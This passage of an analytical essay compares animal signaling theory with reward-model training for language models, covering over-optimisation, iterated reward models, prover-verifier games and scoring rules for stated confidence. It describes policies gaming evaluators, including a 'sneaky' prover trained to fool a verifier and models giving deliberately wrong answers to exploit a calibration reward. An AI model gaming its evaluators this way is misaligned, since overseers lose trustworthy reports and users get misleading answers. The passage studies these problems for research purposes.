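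Here the receivers adapt at every step and the displays grow, yet the signal need not become any more informative. Rowe et al. (2005) report that laboratory evolution and comparisons between species suggest that some coevolution between the sexes resembles an arms race. If resisting the displays harms females, they add, the fitness of females and of the whole population may well decline.

The Mexican fish partly fit both accounts. The chase-away model predicts the weaker feeding responses seen in species with more elaborate bands, but it would also predict weaker attraction to the males, and attraction stayed strong. Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus (2012) later found, in *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap*, that females exposed to the ornament became less efficient at foraging when the food resembled it, although not equally in all species. They took this as support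 for the chase-away model. The two accounts may describe successive stages, with an arms race that lasts until females can distinguish a male's tail from a larva.

In training, the chase-away model predicts that a policy will respond to each new reward model by exaggerating its old trick or finding a new one. If a refit reward model gives less credit for length, the policy might write even longer answers. Retraining would then take work without improving the answers developers get. The hopeful account predicts that true quality will rise each round and that the evaluator's scores will come closer to it.

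### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues tested these predictions for general answer quality, asking whether repeated retraining resolves over-optimisation, postpones it, or replaces one form of it with another. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxy reward models had either 70 million or 160 million.

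The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection for experiments of this kind. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy. They then trained the policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy and the gold model. They ran each variant for four rounds with eight random seeds, except for one variant that had four seeds.

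The version that worked best trained each proxy on all the labels collected so far and restarted the policy from its original checkpoint every round. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. At a given KL distance from the starting model, policies from later rounds also tended to have higher gold scores. The difference was greatest at large distances. Beyond a KL distance of about 200, first-round policies fell to negative gold scores, while fourth-round policies stayed positive.

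Most of the improvement came early, and in most variants it levelled off after about three rounds. Every variant still showed some over-optimisation after four rounds. Average scores also understated the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two diverged again in every round once the policy had moved far enough, and they diverged fastest in the first round. Each new proxy was therefore reliable over a wider range than the last, but it was still a fixed evaluator and could fail outside that range.

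Training on all the labels collected so far gave clearly better results than training on only the latest batch, especially at intermediate distances. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the larger training set, which fits the earlier finding that more data reduces over-optimisation. By the fourth round, keeping the old labels gave the proxy 4,000 training comparisons instead of 1,000.

Two other variants suggest that more data does not explain the whole improvement. In one, the proxy learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, and in the other it learned from a fixed-size sample of old and new comparisons. Both did much better in the fourth round than in the first, although the amount of data had not grown. Labels on the current policy's answers evidently helped more than the same number of labels on the original policy's answers, which is good evidence for the central claim of the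 retraining view.

The researchers also tried combining the successive proxies themselves, by averaging their scores, averaging their parameters, or taking the lowest score any of them gave. With 70-million-parameter proxies, neither kind of averaging improved much on using the newest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results from keeping all the data.

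Where each round's policy started mattered even more, and these results are harder to reconcile with the biological analogy. When training continued from the previous round's policy, any over-optimisation carried over. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues think prolonged training had made its answers less varied, leaving little for further training to select from. Starting each round from a blend of older and newer policies gave steady gains on average, but the seeds that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

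Senders in nature, such as fish and lampreys, carry their tricks into the next generation and cannot return to an original checkpoint. Continuing from the last policy is therefore the closest match to coevolution among these variants, and it did worst. The successful recipe adapts the receiver and also discards whatever the sender has learned. Developers can do this, so the result is useful to them, but it is weaker evidence that adaptation by the receiver is enough on its own. Restarting also limits each policy's improvement to what one round of training allows.

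The labeller in this experiment could not be deceived, because the gold model's preferences defined quality. Human raters can prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one, and a reward model retrained on their choices would learn to reward persuasion. The gold score again did not measure honesty, and the policy was tiny by current standards. The experiment therefore shows what retraining can achieve for small models when the labeller can always recognise the better answer.

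### Evaluators that change during training

Developers were updating reward models well before Wolf and colleagues studied the practice. Wolf and colleagues say that researchers at Anthropic were the first to use the iterated approach, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic's reward models were poorly calibrated for high-scoring answers, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of such answers in the data. They updated the reward model and the policy about once a week with new human feedback, restarting the policy from the same fine-tuned model each time.

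Meta followed a similar schedule for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023. Its researchers collected human preferences in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. In line with the argument for retraining, they said that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Under a weekly schedule, the policy can still exploit each evaluator until the next one replaces it. Some newer methods shorten this lag by updating the evaluator while the policy trains. One is the reward model described earlier, which adapts to the policy's internal states. *DR Tulu* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators, uses another method to train a model that writes long research reports. A judge scores each report against a rubric, a list of criteria, and the system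 revises the rubrics during training so that they keep distinguishing better reports from worse ones. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model outperformed earlier open models built for the same task.

Other developers update the evaluator on tasks whose answers a program can check. Moonshot AI's report on its model Kimi K2 (2025) describes a critic that compares answers to open-ended requests, where no program can tell which is better. During training, the developers keep updating this critic on the policy's latest attempts at checkable tasks, which give it some labels that persuasive writing cannot corrupt. They hope that what the critic learns from these tasks carries over to its more subjective judgments, but whether it does is an empirical question.

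*RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a policy and training a verifier on mathematical problems. The verifier comments on each step of a solution, then judges the whole solution, and is rewarded when its verdict agrees with the known answer. For their size, the policy did well on competition mathematics and the verifier did well on a test of finding errors in reasoning. These results show that an evaluator can learn alongside a policy without training breaking down, but they do not measure whether the policy became more honest about what it did not know.

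Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had already built deception into this kind of training in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to grade-school mathematics problems were correct, and a larger model to play two roles. It earned reward as a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and as a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then retrained the verifier on the provers' solutions and repeated the process.

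Ordinary retraining can address a trick only after the policy has found it and a labeller has noticed it. The sneaky prover is trained to find tricks, and because the correct answers are known, the verifier receives each one with the right label. During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which suggests that these had become easier to check. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the tricks that strengthened the verifier also became more effective against people.

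## The case for a fixed evaluator with the right reward rule

The verifier in that experiment improved because the researchers knew which solutions were correct. Developers with that knowledge could instead build it into the reward rule before training and leave the rule unchanged. Defenders of fixed evaluators argue that training goes wrong when the rule rewards the wrong thing, and that a correct rule can safely stay fixed.

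Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. A textbook example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them, because their own bid affects whether they win but never what they pay. This depends on the seller being committed to the rule. Once the bids are in, the seller could earn more by charging the winner the full bid, but bidders who expected that would bid less.

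A seller has to convince bidders that the rule will hold, but a developer only has to keep the rule unchanged, because training moves the policy towards whatever the rule rewards. Garrido-Merchán lists moving first and writing the payoff rules among the ways someone who controls part of an interaction can change its outcome, and a developer can do both. Training against a fixed rule is a single-agent problem, so the developer can also predict what the policy will tend to do.

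### A fixed rule that keeps the marks honest

Suppose the audit cost c in the running example is 0.75, for instance because checks catch one in ten wrong confident answers and the fine is 7.5. The developer keeps the starting payments of 0.871 and 0.158 throughout training.

| | Marked confident | Marked hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.871 | 0.158 |
| Wrong answer | 0.121 | 0.158 |

The policy gets the most reward by marking correct answers as confident and hedging wrong ones. Without a drift penalty, training therefore produces marks that perfectly separate correct answers from wrong ones, even though the evaluator never changes.

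Let G be the reward for "confident" minus the reward for "hedged". The policy gains by marking a correct answer confident if G is above 0, and loses by marking a wrong answer confident if G is below c. Any fixed G between 0 and c therefore gives honest marks. Even with c = 0.2, a developer could set the rewards at 0.6 for "confident" and 0.5 for "hedged" and still get honest marks.

The rewards don't have to be accurate estimates of how often answers are correct. After training, every confident answer is correct and every hedged one is wrong, so rewards of 0.871 and 0.158 are both poor estimates. They violate Sobel's condition on beliefs, but a reader can still tell from the marks whether each answer is correct. Refitting the evaluator would correct the estimates but make false confidence worthwhile again, as it did with c = 0.65.

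This result relies heavily on the assumption that the policy can detect whether each answer is correct. If it knows only that an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected penalty for confidence is (1 − p)c, and it does best to mark the answer confident when

p > 1 − G/c.

With G = 0.713 and c = 0.75, the threshold is a 5% chance of being correct, so a policy that was 90% sure its answer was wrong would still mark it confident. For "confident" to mean at least a 75% chance of being correct, c would have to be about 2.85. The developer can set the threshold anywhere with a fixed rule, but a penalty just large enough to deter known errors sets it far too low.

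### Learning more by responding less

A small fixed gap works because the evaluator responds less strongly to the mark than the mark's accuracy would justify. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a weaker response can also help when no gap would make signals fully honest. One of its examples is a search engine that ranks websites by their text and metadata, which site owners can adjust to rank higher.

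Each site has a quality q, which the designer of the ranking wants to match, and a gaming ability g, which reflects the owner's skill at manipulation or interest in it. If the ranking gives weight w to the observed data x, then

x = q + m·w·g,

where m measures how easily owners can manipulate the data. The designer assigns the site a rank of w·x plus a constant, and wants the average squared distance between that rank and q to be as small as possible.

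Suppose m = 1 and that q and g are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. If the ranking doesn't use the data, nobody manipulates the data and x equals q. A naive designer who studied data from that period would set w = 1. Owners would then game the ranking, and half the variation in x would come from gaming, so a new regression would give w = 0.5. Owners would game less at that weight, so the next regression would give 0.8, and the one after that 0.61. The weights eventually settle at 0.68, where the regression gives the weight already in use. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point, and it corresponds to an equilibrium between the designer and the site owners.

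The designer can do better by committing to a weight of 0.59. The errors below follow from their formulas, in units of the variance of q:

| Rule | Weight in use | Weight a refit would recommend | Error from lost information | Error from misusing the data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
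| Committed optimum | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

At the fixed point, the designer is already making the best use of the data, so reducing the weight slightly does almost no harm. It also discourages gaming, which makes the data noticeably more informative. The lower weight is hard to maintain because, at 0.59, the best weight for the latest data is 0.74, and switching to it would encourage more gaming.

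Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always lower than any positive fixed-point weight. Commitment reduces the error by only about 9% in this example, but it can matter much more when low-quality senders are the most eager to manipulate, as when sellers who buy fake reviews also cut corners on their products. In extreme cases, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule matches quality almost perfectly.

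A drift penalty can make a policy respond much as these site owners do. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the length of the starting model's answers follows a normal distribution with variance v. If the evaluator adds w to the reward for each extra word, the best policy under a penalty of weight β writes answers that are w·v/β words longer on average. Because v varies across prompts, the same reward produces different amounts of padding, just as website owners differ in gaming ability. Length could therefore become less informative for a developer who refits its weight after every round than for one who deliberately keeps the weight low.

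Developers are also well placed to commit to a reward rule. Frankel and Kartik note that a single college would put itself at a disadvantage to its competitors if it gave test scores less weight than the data justified. A policy in training, however, is usually scored by only one evaluator.

The result has limits. In some signaling games the equilibrium already reveals everything, so commitment can't improve on it. The model also assumes that manipulation becomes more costly as it grows. If false confidence costs nothing (c = 0), reducing the gap doesn't help unless the gap disappears. The conclusion reverses if the designer cares enough about gaming ability itself (in this example, if it gets more than 38% of the weight in what the ranking should match). A developer might care that much if the skill that makes answers look good also makes them clearer. Finally, Frankel and Kartik compare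 only linear rules, which can't treat a suspiciously high signal differently from a moderately high one.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Two marks can express only two degrees of confidence. A developer can instead ask the policy to state the probability that its answer is correct, and pay it by a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, here written so that higher is better:

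1 − (s − a)²,

where s is the stated probability and a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

1 − p(1 − p) − (s − p)².

Only the last term depends on the probability s that the policy reports, and it is zero when s = p. When the true chance is 0.6, the expected reward is 0.76 for reporting 0.6, 0.67 for reporting 0.9, and 0.60 for reporting 1.

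The Brier score compares each statement with the outcome for that answer, whereas the rewards in the running example were averages over past answers. The Brier score's incentive stays correct however the policy changes, so a developer has no reason to refit the score.

Many models are trained with a simpler rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that judging models by accuracy alone rewards them for guessing when they should admit uncertainty. Their alternative gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. In the running example, c and G set the same kind of threshold.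 *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages rewards of this kind over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average equals a reward for correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence, so the Brier score combines the penalties for every threshold.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with this combined reward, a − (s − a)². They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained a second model on mathematics problems. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the difference between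 confidence and accuracy.

| Test questions | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, with Brier term | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Other tasks, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Other tasks, after mathematics training | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

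The Brier term made stated confidence much more accurate while reducing correctness little or not at all. The reward seems to have mattered more than the prompt, which also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty. Adding that analysis to the model trained only for correctness reduced its HotpotQA error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model reached 0.09 without the analysis.

This is good evidence that a fixed rule can train honest reports of confidence, at least on questions like those in training. The evidence is weaker for other questions, where the average error of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers also added up to more than 1. Calibration doesn't have to come from the policy's reward, either. A separate classifier, trained afterwards to predict which answers were correct, had errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24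 on other tasks.

Small changes to the reward rule can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. With the Brier score alone, a policy can earn a perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that adding the correctness reward removes this incentive. An honest report of confidence p then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² in expectation, so an answer more likely to be correct always earns more. If the developer doubles the weight on the Brier term, an honest report earns 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. On those questions, the policy does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero.

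Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found this behavior in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a similar version of HotpotQA:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier term, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
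| Correctness plus Brier term, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, as the calculation predicts. Doubling the weight barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another. By the end of training under a faulty rule, the model might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly honest but useless to someone who wanted an answer.

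Tan and colleagues also found that rules which reward honesty in theory can bias models' confidence differently in practice. Some penalise slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and models trained on them tended to be more overconfident. The plain correctness reward produced the most overconfidence, which *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts from theory. Some work, such as *RL-ARC* (2026), still combines correctness with the Brier score at equal weight.

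### Exaggerating what the evaluator knows

Even when the evaluator knows the true value of every output, paying exactly that value may not be the best rule. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, model the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader here is whoever supplies the reward model, and the follower is the language model, which maximises reward minus the usual drift penalty. (Other researchers give the first move to the policy.)

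In their example, a starting model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the leader sets the rewards equal to those values and β = 1, the drift penalty keeps the model giving the slanted answer 77% of the time, for an average value of 1.23. If the leader sets the rewards to 0 and 3 instead, the model gives the slanted answer 31% of the time and the average value rises to 1.69.

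Wang and colleagues limit rewards to between 0 and B, because a larger range lets the policy move further from the starting model and makes over-optimisation more likely. They prove that the best rule within those limits gives B to every response the user values above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold must equal the average value of the resulting policy's responses. The example fits this rule with B = 3, since the average value of 1.69 lies between the values of the two answers.

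In practice, they estimated the threshold for each prompt from ten sampled responses and replaced the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve. They then used the shaped rewards to steer text generation by two existing models, each with about 8 billion parameters. Average reward was higher than with unshaped rewards in all the reported settings, rising from 3.23 to 3.33 in one and from 3.10 to 3.37 in another. GPT-4 rated the new responses at least as good as those from unshaped rewards 66.8% of the time. Against two simpler ways of rescaling rewards, the figures were 69.6% and 66.7%.

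Those percentages include ties, so they don't show that the method won most comparisons. The tests changed how finished models generated text but did not train a policy. They measured general quality, with no separate measure of honesty. The theorem is more useful here than the experiments because it shows that a fixed reward can do better by departing from the true values.

Wang and colleagues recommend exaggerating, while Frankel and Kartik recommend responding weakly. The advice differs because the evaluators have different information. The search engine has only data that site owners can fake, and a strong response encourages them to fake more. The leader in the Stackelberg game knows what each response is worth, but the drift penalty holds the policy back. A developer might therefore give little weight to features that a policy can imitate and heavy weight to outcomes that someone has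 checked.

The running example also needs a larger penalty c on wrong answers marked confident once it includes a drift penalty. With c = 0.75, hedging a wrong answer earns only 0.037 more than marking it confident, so at β = 0.2 training reduces the share of wrong answers marked confident only from 20% to 17%. Doubling c to 1.5 reduces that share to about 0.5%. Without the drift penalty, the policy would not need c to be this large.

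### Limits of a committed rule

Critics can object that these rules require a reliable check on whether an answer is correct, which is the hardest thing to get. Damani and colleagues could match HotpotQA answers against a known text and check the mathematics with software. But many requests, such as those for advice or a summary of a dispute, have no answer key. Tan and colleagues note that their theory covers only answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong, and that mistakes in checking can distort the confidence a model learns.

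A proper scoring rule makes the policy honest about how likely the checker is to accept an answer, which matches how likely the answer is to be correct only if the checker is right. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct then has a 0.68 chance of being accepted, and the Brier score rewards the policy for stating 0.68 rather than 0.6. The policy can also raise its reward by writing wrong answers that the checker is more likely to accept.

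Retraining an evaluator also depends on accurate labels, so this objection doesn't favour retraining, but it does limit which fixed evaluators the argument for commitment can defend. The audit and the Brier score are fixed rules that use fresh information about each answer. An ordinary frozen reward model uses only the answer and what it learned from old labels, and keeping it fixed also commits the developer to its errors.

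A developer must also foresee which signals the policy might use. Suppose the policy in the running example starts labelling some answers "verified", and the evaluator gives that word a reward of 0.95 while the audit covers only answers marked "confident". Every answer, right or wrong, then gets the highest reward with the new label, and the policy stops using the original marks. Similarly, Damani and colleagues score the number the model states, so their reward does not directly penalise an authoritative tone alongside a stated confidence of 30%. Frankel and Kartik's results suggest giving less weight to features that are easier to manipulate, but the designer has to know which those are. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, even a rule with a single number to reward went wrong when one weight was 2 instead of 1.

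Finally, a committed rule can't adjust when conditions change. If the audit in the running example caught 9% of wrong confident answers instead of 10%, c would fall to 0.675. Marking a wrong answer confident would then earn 0.196, against 0.158 for hedging, and without a drift penalty the policy would learn to mark everything confident. A larger fine can tolerate a weaker audit. With c at 2.85, marking a known error confident would still earn less than hedging even if the audit caught only 3% of them. But the threshold for using "confident" would then fall from a 75% chance of being correct to about 17%, and the evaluator's rewards would not reveal the change.

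Developers can reduce this risk by committing to only part of the system. For instance, they could keep the Brier formula fixed while improving the checker that decides which answers are correct. The incentive to report the checker's verdicts accurately would stay the same, but someone would still have to discover when the checker was wrong.

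## How much honesty an adapting receiver can sustain

Suppose an evaluator learns the truth about every past answer, including those a checker misjudged, and adjusts its rewards as soon as the policy changes. Real labels are less reliable, but this assumption is the most favorable one for adaptation. If honesty still fails, neither delay nor bad labels can be the reason.

### Perfect adaptation in the running example

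The evaluator now gives each answer a reward equal to the fraction of answers with the same mark that are correct. This fraction is undefined for an unused mark, so we assume that an evaluator that had seen no hedged answers would treat one as wrong and give it no reward. This is a natural guess because hedging avoids the audit penalty, which gives a sender more reason to hedge when its answer is wrong.

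When c = 0, the policy marks every answer confident, as it did against the fixed evaluator. The adapting evaluator lowers the reward for the mark from 0.871 to 0.6, which is accurate on average. But it would give the same reward if it couldn't see the marks, because they carry no information about which answers are correct. Adaptation alone therefore leads the evaluator to disregard the marks.

The payment can't fall any further, because 60% of the policy's answers are correct. A wrong answer marked confident therefore earns at least 0.6 − c, while a hedged one earns nothing. As long as c is below 0.6, the policy keeps marking everything confident. Above 0.6, it hedges some of its wrong answers, which makes the confident mark more accurate and raises the payment for it. The balance comes when a wrong answer earns the same with either mark. If x is the share of wrong answers marked confident,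 that happens when

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4x) = c.

| Audit cost c | Wrong answers marked confident | Payment for "confident" | Average penalty per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 17% | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 1 or more | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |

Under the fixed rewards of 0.871 and 0.158, an audit penalty of 0.75 was enough for full honesty. The same penalty produces less honesty with a perfectly adapting evaluator, because the evaluator rewards the confident mark more as the mark becomes more accurate, which makes false confidence more tempting. To remove the temptation completely, the penalty has to match the difference between the rewards for being believed and disbelieved, which is 1.

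The equilibrium marks at c = 0.75 still carry some information. If the evaluator used its payments as estimates of correctness, its average squared error would be 0.15, compared with 0.24 without marks. With the starting model's marks, the error would be 0.12, so at this audit cost the marks were more informative before training than they are at equilibrium.

False confidence doesn't benefit the policy overall. Accurate rewards average 0.6 before penalties however the policy uses the marks, so false marks only move reward from correct answers to wrong ones. At c = 0.75, penalties then reduce the average to 0.45. A policy that could commit to honest marks would keep the 0.6, but an ordinary training update treats the current rewards as fixed and favours whatever scores higher under them.

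### An equilibrium in which every answer is hedged

In another equilibrium, which exists at every value of c, the policy hedges every answer and the evaluator gives each a reward of 0.6. If the evaluator would give a confident answer 0.6 or less, the policy gains nothing by giving one. The marks again carry no information, and because no confident answers appear, the evaluator never sees data that contradict its low valuation of them.

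Economists usually consider such an equilibrium implausible because it requires the evaluator to hold an unreasonable belief about unexpected confident answers. Suppose c = 0.75 and such an answer appears. If it were wrong, it could earn at most 0.25, so hedging would have been better. If it were correct, it could earn as much as 1. Only a correct answer could have gained from being marked confident, so the evaluator should reward it with 1, and the policy would then start marking its correct answers confident. This argument applies a test called the Intuitive Criterion.

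The test rules out the all-hedged equilibrium whenever c is above 0.4. At lower positive values, a wrong answer could also gain, but only from a payment above 0.6 + c, whereas a correct answer gains from any payment above 0.6. Stricter tests rule out the equilibrium there too, because of that difference. When c = 0 there is no difference, and the equilibrium is the all-confident one with the two words exchanged.

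Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* gives a reason to be careful with this kind of argument. He studied a model in which workers buy education to show employers that they are able, and education costs able workers less. He let large populations adapt, either by imitating successful members or by switching to best responses a few at a time, instead of asking what employers should infer from an unexpected signal. In one version, workers could choose between a level of education costly enough to support full honesty and a cheaper level. From most random starting points, the populations ended up with partial information or none. Silence was a common result, contrary to the Intuitive Criterion. These results don't establish how training behaves, but nothing built into a reward model fitted only to hedged answers would make it score a confident one favourably.

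### Shared interests or unequal costs

Adaptation makes the evaluator's beliefs correct. For the marks to be informative as well, the policy's expected net reward for marking an answer confident, rather than leaving it unmarked, must be higher when the answer is correct than when it is wrong. A penalty that is the same for both doesn't create this difference.

*Co-operative and competitive signalling*, a study of food and alarm calls, illustrates the problem with a simple game. One animal finds food half the time, knows whether it has, and can call or stay silent. Calling costs the same whether or not there is food. Another animal can respond at a cost to itself. Apart from that cost, a response affects the two animals' payoffs only if there is food. Honest calling with trusting responses is stable only if both animals gain from a true call and each one's gain exceeds its own cost. If either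 would lose from a true call, no calling cost makes communication stable. Simulated populations of 100 animals that began honest gave results consistent with this after 500 generations.

A developer would meet the same difficulty by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every confident mark. The penalty is the same for correct and wrong answers, so it can discourage the mark but can't make it honest. With a penalty of exactly 0.713, the starting model's marks could in principle persist, because every answer would get a reward of 0.158 with either mark. But if the policy drifted, the reward wouldn't restore those marks.

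One way to sustain honesty is to give the policy and evaluator a shared interest. The Brier score does this when the evaluator takes the stated probability at face value, because an inaccurate statement then lowers both their payoffs by the same amount. The other way is to penalize false signals more heavily than true ones, as the audit does.

### The handicap principle and its critics

Zahavi's handicap principle holds that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is wasteful, and only a male in good condition can bear the waste. The idea gained wide acceptance in 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm it.

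In Grafen's model, a male's chance of survival is his quality raised to the power of his signal's strength. If quality runs from 0 to 1, raising the strength from 1 to 2 reduces the chance of survival by a tenth for a male of quality 0.9 (from 0.90 to 0.81) and by half for a male of quality 0.5 (from 0.50 to 0.25). *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2023) argues that Grafen misread his own model, and that this difference keeps the signal honest while waste plays no part.

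The general proof by Számadó and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its conclusion that honest signals can be free, shows why. Suppose a sender of quality q gets benefit B from an amount z of some resource, and the receiver does best to give ẑ. The sender would like more than ẑ. To make ẑ the sender's best choice too, add to B a function of the form

T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

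where B′ and B″ are the first and second derivatives of B. The second term cancels the sender's gain from asking for slightly more. The third, with ε above 0, ensures that ẑ is a peak, so that small departures in either direction make the sender worse off. D(q) is what an honest sender pays, and it plays no part in either condition.

The running example has the same structure. At c = 1 an honest policy never incurs the penalty, and the largest total penalties in the table occur at c = 0.6, where the marks are useless. Adding a flat reward or penalty to every answer, whatever its mark, would change D but not the policy's choice of marks.

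One species of paper wasp penalizes false signals. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, describes how broken spots on a wasp's face indicate its fighting ability. The markings probably take very few resources to produce, but weak fighters with the markings of strong ones suffer more aggression from other wasps than honest signalers do.

Chisausky and colleagues nevertheless think the criticism has left a misleading impression. They agree that the handicap principle is false as a claim about all honest signals, but they defend what they call the handicap hypothesis, that a signal can be honest because it costs some senders more than others, even when honest senders also bear a cost. Számadó, Zachar and Penn reject both the hypothesis and the principle. They note, for instance, that peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones,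 which is hard to explain if the train is a handicap.

Much of this disagreement is over what counts as a handicap. Both sides agree that the potential cost of cheating deters it, and that the cost honest senders incur does not determine whether a signal is stable. Chisausky and colleagues add that the benefits of a response can keep signals honest, just as costs can. If begging exposes all chicks to the same risk from predators, it may still be worthwhile only for the hungry ones, because food is worth more to them.

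A laboratory experiment with people also supports the emphasis on trade-offs. In the 2022 study *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, people played a signaling game under several cost schemes. *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* reports that players were honest in every version where the trade-off differed between types of sender, whether honest signals were costly, free or beneficial. It also predicts dishonesty where the trade-off is the same for all senders. For example, an edible butterfly will benefit from copying a toxic species' wing pattern if it can grow the pattern at the same cost as the toxic species does.

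### Partly honest equilibria

A signal can still be useful when the penalty for cheating is too small to ensure full honesty. At c = 0.75, the policy marks all its correct answers and half its wrong ones as confident, and the evaluator partly believes the confident answers. Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger (2013) proposed that much animal communication works this way. Scientific American's *Hunger Game* explains their idea with peacocks. The best males always grow long tails, some of the others do too, and peahens accept a long-tailed male only some of the time.

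The proposal addresses two difficulties with fully honest costly signals. Researchers often fail to find the expected costs; begging, for example, has a low cost for most bird species. Bergstrom and colleagues had also shown in 1997 that the costs needed for full honesty can be so high that both sides would be better off if the signal had never evolved. Partial honesty can persist with low-cost signals, but it can still be bad for the sender. In the running example, the policy averages 0.45 in the mixed equilibrium at c = 0.75, but would average 0.6 if it hedged everything.

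In the begging game, even a small cost can sustain partial honesty. One of Kane and Zollman's conditions for this is that a parent who can't tell the chicks apart prefers to keep the food. Parents can therefore respond to begging so rarely that the reward for false begging falls to its cost. The evaluator in the running example can't lower the reward as far, because a confident mark is worth at least 0.6 to the policy, so the example's mixed equilibria begin only at c = 0.6.

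Several studies suggest that partial honesty can arise through evolution or learning. In Kane and Zollman's model, chicks had both a costly signal and a cheap one, and they evolved partly honest use of the cheap signal far more often than full honesty with the costly one. Catteeuw and Manderick, in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, found a similar mixture among simulated individuals that learn, which is closer to training than inheritance is. Honest signaling could emerge alongside dishonesty even where full honesty was not stable. Rubin and colleagues observed people developing partly informative signals in a laboratory game designed to have a mixed equilibrium.

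Evidence from wild animals is harder to interpret. Blue-footed booby parents sometimes ignore an intensely begging chick for up to 20 minutes and then feed it. That looks like the partial response the theory predicts, but the biologist Hugh Drummond told Scientific American that the parents might be waiting for the food to digest enough to bring up. The proportions of honest and dishonest signals are also unlikely to stay steady. *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria* (Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton, 2025) added the random variation of real evolution to a signaling game. Populations moved towards the mixed equilibrium and then swung around it, often drastically.

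### Inflated claims that fool nobody

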